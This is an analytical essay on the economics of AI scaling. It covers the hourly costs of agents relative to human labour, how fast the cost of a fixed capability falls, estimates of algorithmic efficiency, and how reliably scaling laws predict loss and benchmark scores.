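- **The saturation point.** Here the slope of the curve has fallen to a tenth, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the plateau seems to begin.

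Strictly speaking, diminishing marginal returns set in before the sweet spot, rather than at it as he describes. They begin when each further dollar adds less than the one before. At the sweet spot, the next dollar adds as much as the average dollar so far, and beyond it the average gain per dollar falls.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human-hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |
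| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

GPT-5's costs rise steeply as tasks approach the longest it can complete. A 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much.

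Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Horizons differed by a factor of about 15, while sweet-spot costs differed by a factor of 100. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that some are already close to human wages. If so, practical uses of agents will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

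Ord also cautioned that the chart covers few models and that he did not fit trend lines or plot hourly cost against release date. Some agents hold back their answers until the budget has almost run out, which puts a late jump in their curves. METR also seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's price, and he suspected that the estimates were several times too high. If they were four times too high, o3 would cost under $90 an hour at its full horizon, less than the human. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller on a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, which supports his suspicion. Longer horizons are still linked to heavier use of compute.

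His own figures also give some reason to doubt a simple upward trend. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a longer horizon, but its sweet-spot rate was the same. GPT-5 came out four months after o3 and cost about a third as much per hour near the top of its range, on longer tasks. That comparison would hold even if a pricing error affected both OpenAI models equally. Differences between developers could therefore explain much of the correlation.

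### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in February 2026 that inference bills can grow for two reasons. Agents may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if humans did them, or they may be spending more on compute relative to the human cost of the same task. He uses "inference scaling" only for the second, because gains from spending a larger fraction of the human cost run out as the AI's cost approaches the human's. Gains from doing larger tasks at the same fraction don't have this limit.

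Suppose a human costs $120 an hour and a model completes one-hour tasks for $12 each. The table compares a better model that completes eight-hour tasks at the same hourly rate with the old model pushed to eight-hour tasks by extra compute alone. The old model's figures use Greenblatt's example of poor but still significant returns, in which each doubling of the horizon takes eight times the compute, so the three doublings from one hour to eight take 512 times the compute.

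| Agent | Task length | Agent's cost | Human cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $12 | $120 | 10% |
| Better model | 8 hours | $96 | $960 | 10% |
| Old model with more compute | 8 hours | $6,144 | $960 | 640% |

The better model's bill is eight times as large, but its cost relative to the human has not changed. More generally, if a model's horizon H grows as spending raised to the power e, its cost relative to a human grows as H^(1/e − 1). This relative cost is constant when e = 1. In the last row e is 1/3, so relative cost grows with the square of the task length.

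Greenblatt expects each model to start with e close to 1, at a low fraction of human cost, and then to level off. A more capable model would extend the straight stretch to longer tasks and lower the cost a little. He illustrated this with curves labelled "fake data", and he only suspects that most progress in 2025 took this form. He thinks some advances, such as those behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably came instead from making good use of much more compute relative to human cost.

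Ord's hourly cost already accounts for the size of the task, since $12 an hour is 10% of a $120 hourly wage. So the distinction does not undermine his measure, although it does undermine arguments from total tokens or total cost per task. Ord and Greenblatt differ over which part of the curve matters. Ord's saturation points are near the plateau, where METR's headline horizons come from, whereas Greenblatt looks for gains at a low, fixed fraction of human cost. Both could be right, because peak performance could become more expensive per hour while the horizon available at 10% of human cost also lengthens every year. An employer who wants to use agents would care mainly about the horizon at 10%, while a forecaster who extends METR's headline trend needs to know the cost of peak performance.

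In a comment exchange recorded in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord pointed out that the early part of some METR curves was even steeper than Greenblatt assumed, with horizons growing as the fifth power of spending or faster. Greenblatt answered, and Ord accepted, that the curves show how an agent performs when METR cuts it off early, not the best it could do on a small budget. An agent that leaves part of a task until its budget is nearly gone, as GPT-5 does, will look useless at low cost even if it could have finished cheaply.

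Each sweet spot is therefore an upper limit on the model's lowest hourly cost, even if METR had the prices right. The error is largest for agents that answer late. If those agents also tend to have long horizons, as GPT-5 did, the error could produce some of the correlation that Ord found. Ord has since said that his data are enough to raise the question but "not to really answer it".

### Paying for failed attempts

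An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and Ord's hourly costs do not include retries. If recognising a failure costs nothing and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the cost per completed task at the horizon is twice the cost per attempt. This cost rises quickly for longer tasks.

Ord's earlier half-life model assumes a constant failure rate, so a task of length t takes an agent with horizon h an average of 2^(t/h) attempts. If each attempt costs 10% as much as a human would, whatever the task's length, the cost per success is 40% of the human cost at twice the horizon and 160% at four times. The agent breaks even at 3.3 horizons. Halving its price moves the break-even point to 4.3 horizons, while doubling its horizon doubles the length of task it can do economically. Ord likewise concluded from a reader's model that even dramatic price cuts do little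 for tasks much longer than the horizon, so horizons themselves have to keep growing.

The declining failure rates that Hamilton fitted are more favourable to agents. With his typical value of k = 0.6, the break-even point is 7.4 horizons. Both results are probably too optimistic, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to be unable to do it at all, and checking its work also costs money.

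### Returns to longer runs differ between models

Ord and Greenblatt both expect curves to bend, but neither can say what determines where a particular model's curve bends. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, using 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks fall into ten categories, from speeding up code for graphics chips to formal mathematics, and they compared four or five models in each. An agent works on a task for hours and receives feedback, while the benchmark records its best verified score at set times.

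They describe a model's average score q in a category, as a fraction of the maximum, by

q/(1 − q) = e^A·(τ/τ₀)^κ.

Here τ is the running time as a share of the full budget, and τ₀ is the time of the first checkpoint. A sets the model's starting score, and κ sets how fast its odds rise with more time. The researchers predicted A and κ from each model's results on 29 other benchmarks, which they condensed into five numbers. Starting score and growth depended on different mixtures of abilities. In formal mathematics, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 began with similar scores, but the gap between them widened as they ran for longer.

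Zheng and colleagues fitted the curves to the early part of the runs and predicted the later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points out of 100. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1, and fitting a separate curve to each model gave 2.5, so using the other benchmarks helped only slightly. The researchers also report which benchmarks correlate with continued improvement, such as scientific reasoning tests in the software engineering category. With five models per category and 29 benchmarks, some of those correlations could easily be due to chance.

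The later gains were uneven, and this is the result that bears most on cost. The average score rose from 38.3 at the end of the first interval to 44.9 at the end of the last, but the share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. On AutoLab's system optimisation tasks, three models had made 91–100% of their observed gains by 60% of the time budget, while Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had made only 71.5%. If an evaluator gives every model the same budget, some will use much of it after their scores have levelled off, as Ord found in METR's data.

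Users can avoid part of this expense. Zheng and colleagues devised a rule that uses a run's progress to predict whether continuing is worthwhile. When they replayed recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. Stopping every AutoLab run 30% early would have lowered scores by about 10%. Outsiders cannot yet check the AutoLab result because the team has withheld the individual runs. The study measures running time, not dollars or human hours, so it cannot show whether newer agents are becoming more expensive relative to human labour. It does suggest that the cost of near-peak performance depends heavily on when the user stops the agent.

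### More tokens and more agents

The human line on METR's chart is straight almost by definition, but whether people gain more than models from spending longer on the same task is an empirical question. In an essay from autumn 2026, Ord asks whether an AI benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a human does from ten times the time. If it benefits less, a given model must become more expensive relative to a person as the required quality of the work rises, although its successor may start from a lower cost.

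Very long runs can exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once, which is about a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The software then compresses earlier reasoning into a summary, a step called compaction. Ord guesses that returns to longer reasoning drop somewhat at this point, and that running many agents in parallel could then become competitive. He is unsure how large the advantage would be. Ten agents that have each produced 900,000 tokens also have to exchange summaries, because they cannot read all of one another's work.

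In a second essay, Ord asks how the powers of such swarms scale with the number of agents. Two OpenAI swarms prompted the essay, including one of 1,200 agents that the company had meant to evaluate separately. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes swarms as another way to turn compute into performance, at least up to a point. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's announcement that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Naam is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He finds that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he would like more experimental data.

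A swarm of agents can be worth paying for even when it raises the hourly cost. If ten agents finish a job in a tenth of the time one agent would take, they use the same total compute, so the hourly cost does not change. If they need a fifth of the time, the hourly cost doubles, but a customer with a deadline may still be happy to pay it. Employers make the same trade when they add people to a project. Greenblatt's human baseline is a single unassisted worker, so a comparison with swarms would need a baseline of human teams that includes the time they lose to coordination.

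### Data that would decide the question

An evaluator could settle most of the dispute by running models from several years on the same tasks at several budgets. The evaluator would need to tell each agent its budget in advance so that it could plan, and would record tokens as well as actual prices, because a developer can lower prices by cutting its profit margin without making its agents more efficient. The evaluator could then report each model's time horizon at 1%, 10% and 100% of human cost.

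If Greenblatt is right, the horizon at 10% of human cost will lengthen about as fast as METR's headline horizon. If it lags far behind, Ord is right that heavier spending drives part of the headline trend. The headline trend can't show which of them is right, because METR reports the best performance regardless of cost, and Ord would not be surprised if the trend kept rising partly through more spending on inference. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. That would work only if the costs came from the same point on every model's curve, and METR's total costs don't.

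The faster prices fall for an existing capability, the less any rise in hourly cost would delay its practical use. If prices fell fourfold each year, as Ord assumed in his o3 forecast, an agent that first managed a task at three times the human cost would match the human cost in under ten months. If the hourly cost of peak performance also rose by 60% a year, that delay would grow by about four months each year.

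## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

Fixed-capability cost is the cost, at a given date, of reaching a level of performance set earlier. It has been falling quickly, and how long users wait for an expensive agent to become affordable depends on it. Frontier cost, the cost of running the day's best models at their best, has been rising. Ben Cottier described the tension between the two in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

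### Both costs on the same benchmarks

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Price of Progress*. They combined Epoch's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark with archived price lists from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the team used the cheapest provider's price each time. They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults.

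They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t,

where price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, t is time in years, and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. For models with the same score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a cost-conscious user would not choose it. The brackets below give 90% confidence intervals.

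| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all developers | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7–32.2) | too few models | – |

Gundlach and his co-authors summarise the fall in the price of a fixed capability as a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so providers cannot charge much more than their computing costs, and changes in open-weight prices should mostly reflect changes in technology. Removing hardware gains from the fall in open-weight prices leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

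The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include no fall in cost. The factor of 3 describes only the most cost-effective models. Across all open-weight models in the sample, the hardware-adjusted factor was 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA-Diamond, which would mean that a given GPQA-Diamond score became slightly more expensive to reach.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by 3 to 18 times a year. This range is rough because each benchmark had only five to seven record results. In an example from the paper, prices fall tenfold but the next percentage point of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record costs ten times as much.

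Higher spending accounts for some of the progress in scores. Among the cost-effective models, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA-Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year with the cost of the run held fixed. The same adjustment lowered the rate less on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.1 to 0.89. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL helped most on mathematics and programming and does not directly raise the cost of inference. Ord thinks RL improves performance mainly through longer answers. Both views can be right only if later models learned to reason more briefly or became cheaper per token.

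### Why price estimates range from 1.7 to 64 times a year

Other estimates of the fall are both much lower and much higher.

| Source | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | A token from a model of given capability, across the market | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, on the most cost-effective models | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI | The cheapest way to reach a given performance | 13 times |
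| A LessWrong analysis of coding tests | A given score on two coding benchmarks | about 64 times |

The last row comes from *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*. GPT-4's score on WeirdML cost about $0.60 to achieve. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, later matched it for $0.0014, over 400 times cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI described the price of AI as "falling 13x year over year".

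Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, produced the lowest estimate, a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. He used a hedonic index, as a statistical agency might, regressing prices on a measure of quality to estimate how the price of a given quality changes. He took quality from 4,605 benchmark scores, combined by much the same method as the ECI. A conventional price index, which follows each product from month to month, fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Such an index works badly for AI because developers seldom change a model's price after launch, and improvement arrives as a new model at a similar price.

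Zhu's figure is lower partly because his index covers the whole market, while the threshold studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a set capability level. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Zhu also followed the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price per token still fell only by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the threshold.

The measured decline also depends on whether cost is counted per token or per task. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million, as Epoch AI reported in its reply to Ord. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much, and an index of token prices would have risen. Token prices can also overstate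 the decline, since many reasoning models are cheap per token but use far more tokens.

A price per completed task would avoid this problem, but Zhu could not establish whether it had fallen. Artificial Analysis measured token use per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The index rose or fell depending on the method, and every interval included zero. He withdrew a per-task result published in the first version of the paper. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate, so he cannot use them to test that estimate.

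The series is short and uneven. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall in Zhu's main index, because cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered it then. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. At its average pace, it would have dropped by about 0.30 in logarithmic terms, and the interval for those months rules out a drop of more than 0.19. The pause therefore looks real for token prices, but one popular release could end it. Zhu warns against using his rate as a forecast.

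### Where the savings come from

Better hardware explains a modest share of the fall in cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the gain in AI chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, close to what Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Counting only arithmetic may understate hardware's contribution, because inference also depends on memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their compute had grown 2.6-fold. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, hardware produced part of the threefold gain that *The Price of Progress* attributes to algorithms.

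A model generates each token with a forward pass, one run through its network, and developers have made these passes cheaper. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's written reasoning. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year, which is possible only because small models have improved.

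Models can also use fewer passes, as the FrontierMath comparison shows. Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Competition lowers prices without making anything more efficient. Prices fell 2.5 times as fast across all developers as among open-weight models on AIME, and 1.15 times as fast on GPQA-Diamond. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* also found that prices fell less, and more evenly, for openly licensed models. Some of the difference might come from techniques that closed developers keep secret. Any price decline that comes from shrinking profit margins has to stop when the price reaches the cost of running the model.

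Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the fall in cost might slow. There is probably a size below which no model has strong general abilities, however well it is distilled from a larger one. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may overstate the fall for real work.

### Does efficiency only lower the constant?

To test Ord's objection that efficiency lowers the constant but leaves the slope alone, let C(a, t) be the cost of reaching capability a in year t, and suppose that efficiency cuts every cost threefold each year:

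C(a, t) = k·3^(−t)·e^(a/b).

Here k sets the starting level of costs, and b says how much capability a given multiple of spending buys.

1. On any one date, going from a to a + s multiplies the cost by e^(s/b). Neither k nor t appears in this multiple, so Ord is right about the slope.
2. Now hold spending at a constant amount S and solve S = k·3^(−t)·e^(a/b) for a.
3. The result is a = b·ln(S/k) + (b·ln 3)·t.
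4. Capability therefore rises by b·ln 3, or about 1.1·b, every year without any increase in spending.

The table shows this for steps of exactly that size, each of which costs three times as much as the one before.

| Capability | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $100 | $33 | $11 | $4 |
| Level 2 | $300 | $100 | $33 | $11 |
| Level 3 | $900 | $300 | $100 | $33 |
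| Level 4 | $2,700 | $900 | $300 | $100 |

In each column, costs triple from one level to the next, which is Ord's multiple. Along each row, the cost of a fixed capability falls. A buyer who spends $100 every year moves down the diagonal and gains a level a year. Reaching level 4 in year 0 would cost 27 times as much, so the tripling makes it expensive to get ahead of schedule but does not stop progress on a constant budget.

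Growth in spending adds to this, so a buyer who triples spending every year gains two levels a year instead of one.

The regression in *The Price of Progress* has the same form, with logit(score) as a and 1/β₁ as b. It assumes a constant slope, so it cannot test Ord's claim that efficiency leaves the slope unchanged. The paper's separate estimates for bands of GPQA scores are more informative. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. If both rates applied at the same time, the cost ratio between high and low scores would have shrunk 18-fold a year, a large improvement in the slope. But the high scores were also the most recently achieved. The first model to reach a score often costs far more than necessary, which makes early savings easy, so how recently each score was first reached may explain much of the difference.

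Zhu's data provide another check, but whether the cost curve appears to flatten depends on which benchmarks link old and new models in his capability scale. With all ten benchmarks, one more standard deviation of capability went with a price per token 3.5 times as high in his earliest 13-month window and 1.9 times as high in his latest. Six of the ten show signs that newer models may have trained on the questions, and without those six the multiple rose from 1.3 to 1.6. The two versions of the scale rank the models almost identically, but the distances between models differ enough to reverse the trend.

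The reply to Ord assumes that the yearly saving also applies to capabilities nobody has reached, which is a weaker point in its argument. Price data cannot confirm this, since a capability has no price until somebody sells it. Distillation in particular needs a stronger model to copy. It can make level 3 cheap once someone has paid to reach it, but it cannot help a developer with a constant budget reach level 4 first. Part of the measured fall in prices therefore results from rising spending at the frontier.

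### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Studies of training compute address the question more directly, because they measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute, a reduction of about 1.7 times a year. Hernandez and Brown thought this figure might strongly understate the progress, because it leaves out whatever older methods could not have done with any realistic amount of compute.

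*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Whitfill has argued that the true total may be about ten times smaller, because the developers with the best methods also tended to have the most compute. That correction would lower the yearly rate only to about 2 times.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong post, estimated far higher rates, from 16 to 60 times a year. It measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability after someone first reaches it. At 3 times a year, a thousandfold reduction takes over six years, while at 60 times it takes about 20 months.

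The gap exists partly because the estimates measure different things. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well a model predicts text, while the LessWrong post used benchmark results, which also benefit from RL, distillation and practice on similar questions. Cost declines also look steeper if the first model to reach a capability level was inefficient. The post's author accepted that this may be true of xAI's Grok models, but replied that costs also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at levels without such models. A critic in the comments found those numbers plausible for the cost of achieving benchmark scores but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. The lower estimates are safer for forecasting what new capabilities a constant budget can achieve, because they depend less on copying models that somebody else paid to train.

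### Gains that appear only at scale

All these figures treat efficiency as one multiplier that is the same for large and small budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by undoing the period's main inventions one at a time in small models. Most inventions each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. They judged that other published innovations added less than another factor of ten. They could therefore explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale, far short of 22,000.

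Most of the rest seems to come from improvements whose benefits grow with compute. The team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets, the team estimated an advantage of about 77 times. Switching from the 2020 scaling recipe to Chinchilla's also saves more at larger budgets. Extrapolating to 2023, the team estimated that these two changes supplied 88% of the gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

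The yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as the cube root of compute, and compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. Even if nobody invents anything, measured efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year relative to the LSTM but does not improve relative to an early transformer. Some of the improvement attributed to the passage of time is due to growth in compute.

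The finding partly weakens and partly supports Ord's argument. The transformer improved the exponent of the scaling law, and this change of slope is the kind of advance he says would impress him. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered such changes and judged them negligible. But only developers who keep increasing their compute get the saving, so the factor of 3 in C(a, t) might shrink if budgets stopped growing.

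*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case. The usual model sets capability equal to A·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is min(A, T)·T, in which algorithms help only up to the level that compute can exploit. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If T then rises to 100, capability becomes 10,000. In this model, a sudden leap in algorithms, perhaps from automated research, would not have its full effect until training compute also increased.

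That paper overstates its evidence against the usual model by calling it conclusive. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. The paper also offers another reading, that researchers found methods suited to large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, a long halt in that growth might shift them toward methods that work at a fixed size.

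### How often efficiency must double

Lu compares the efficiency doublings that he thinks scaling needs to Moore's law, around which the chip industry organised itself. He separates logical compute, which is the work a scaling law refers to, from the physical burden of doing it. If P is power, T is time and E is efficiency in operations per joule, then the energy needed is

P·T = C/E.

Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, sparser networks and better software can all raise E, but the energy bill still grows whenever C grows faster than E.

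Lu then asks what a constant yearly supply of energy achieves if efficiency doubles β times a year. Adding up the compute over t years gives

C(t) = C₀·(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2)),

and reducible loss falls as a small power of C(t). With the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, ten years bring the following.

| Efficiency gain | Accumulated compute, with C₀ = 1 | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
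| None | 11 | 69% |
| Doubles every two years | 90 | 50% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 347 | 40% |
| Triples every year | about 54,000 | 18% |

The 16-month doubling is Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers. Lu also cites a fall of more than 280 times in two years in the cost of running a GPT-3.5-level model, or about four halvings a year. He cautions that the two rates are not comparable, since the first concerns training a model and the second the price of using one. Only the first kind of gain makes a new training run cheaper, so putting the second rate into his formula would greatly exaggerate what a developer can train on a constant budget.

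Lu overstates his case when he calls the doublings a requirement, because a developer can also increase its compute by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Those rates imply that cheaper computation contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year to the growth in physical compute, and that higher spending accounted for the rest.

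## Predictability as a defence of scaling

Defenders of scaling answer the charge of poor returns by pointing out that scaling laws give developers some idea of what the next increase in training spending will achieve. As Lu writes, "Returns decline, but they do not become arbitrary." Each step costs a large multiple of the one before, but a developer that knows both the cost and the result in advance can decide whether the step is worth taking.

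A forecast can be valuable even when returns are poor. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the finished model will earn either $1.8 billion or nothing, with equal probability. The expected revenue is $900 million, so the developer should not go ahead. Now suppose that $50 million of small experiments would reveal the outcome beforehand. The developer would pay for the large run only if it was going to succeed, and its expected profit would be $350 million. The forecast removes the risk of paying for a failure, although it does not improve the return on compute. It could also count against scaling if it showed that the next model would earn less than it cost.

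The word "predictable" covers three different claims, and a scaling law directly supports only the claim about loss.

| Claim | Example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss follows from compute | A hundredfold rise in compute will halve the reducible loss | A scaling law |
| Capability follows from loss | A model with that loss will solve 60% of these problems | A separate fit for each test |
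| Capability follows a timetable | Models will solve 60% of these problems by 2028 | The scaling law, the fit for the test and a forecast of inputs |

### Room to grow

Predictability would not have helped much if developers could not have afforded the next few steps of scaling. Ord says Sutskever and Amodei were impressed because a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than any earlier experiment had used. In his Forethought essay, he adds that a powerful system would be worth even that price, because it might replace more than half of all human labour or bring forward discoveries that would have taken people centuries. A developer with enough money can accept what Ord calls "poor but predictable scaling" if it knows the price and values the result highly enough.

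*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that institutions had started building large models because scaling laws made the results predictable and because the models could be used in profitable products such as search engines.

This argument weakens as developers run out of room to increase compute. On Ord's figures, GPT-4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. Some of the early growth was also easy in a way that cannot be repeated. In STVP's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2024), a clip from a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that scaling was so rapid because people already had data centres that they were not using for single training runs, and could make a lot of progress just by reassigning them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to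 2025 an age of scaling and 2026 onward another age of research, give or take a few years. The scaling laws could remain accurate throughout, since a developer may know what the next step costs but be unable to afford it.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

A forecast of this kind takes four steps:

1. Train a series of small models by the method planned for the large one.
2. Fit a curve that relates their loss to their compute.
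3. Extend the curve to the large budget and record the prediction.
4. Train the large model and compare.

The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted reliable forecasts because a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error. It fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, to models that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results, and measured loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy".

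If Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, none of the small models used more than about 2e21 FLOP, half of Ord's figure for GPT-2. Fifty training runs of that size would together have used half a percent as much compute as the final run.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises. These forecasts used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the formula

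−mean(log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the forecast on the easiest problems.

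This is good evidence that a developer can forecast some aspects of a model with little compute. But OpenAI could use only problems that every small model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts, because otherwise it could not estimate a pass rate. The method therefore cannot predict performance on problems that small models never solve, which may be the ones a developer wants a larger model for. OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, as an example of a capability that was hard to predict. Earlier models had become worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

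Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute.

### How far to trust a forecast of loss

A more transparent test comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, using runs of at most 3e18 FLOP. It then predicted the losses of five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

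For language models at today's budgets, a 1% error in predicted loss would be large compared with the gain from scaling. On the published Chinchilla fit, a 70-fold increase from GPT-4's compute lowers total loss by only 3–4%, so a 1% error is more than a quarter of the improvement.

Forecasts for language models also depend on which formula is used. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted several formulas to 400 data points and used them to predict seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute. Two newer formulas did substantially better than Chinchilla's.

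The small models have to be well tuned too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with varying hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With only four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see any scaling law. With 64 the law was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

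Even with good tuning, the scaling laws that Lourie et al. fitted to separate samples agreed near the data but diverged beyond it, because each sample gave a different irreducible loss. At very large budgets, the prediction is little more than an estimate of that loss. When they compared two transformer designs that place a normalisation step in different positions, which design was predicted to do better at large scale depended on whether the fits assumed that both had the same irreducible loss. A developer could therefore have a sound law for each design and still not know which to scale up. Lourie et al. also note that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model, so small-scale forecasts have not yet made research as cheap as the early scaling laws led people to expect.

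### From loss to benchmark scores

A developer ultimately wants a model that can do things, and capability does not always follow loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text. They checked whether performance y on each task followed a simple function of the loss x:

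y = a·e^(c·x) + b.

A close fit would let a developer predict the scores of larger models from their loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) showed a close fit. On the other 28, performance fell as loss improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a flat stretch.

The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison between models. Gadre's models trained on the web collection RedPajama and those trained on another, C4, were tested on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to reach them sooner when it was measured on computer code.

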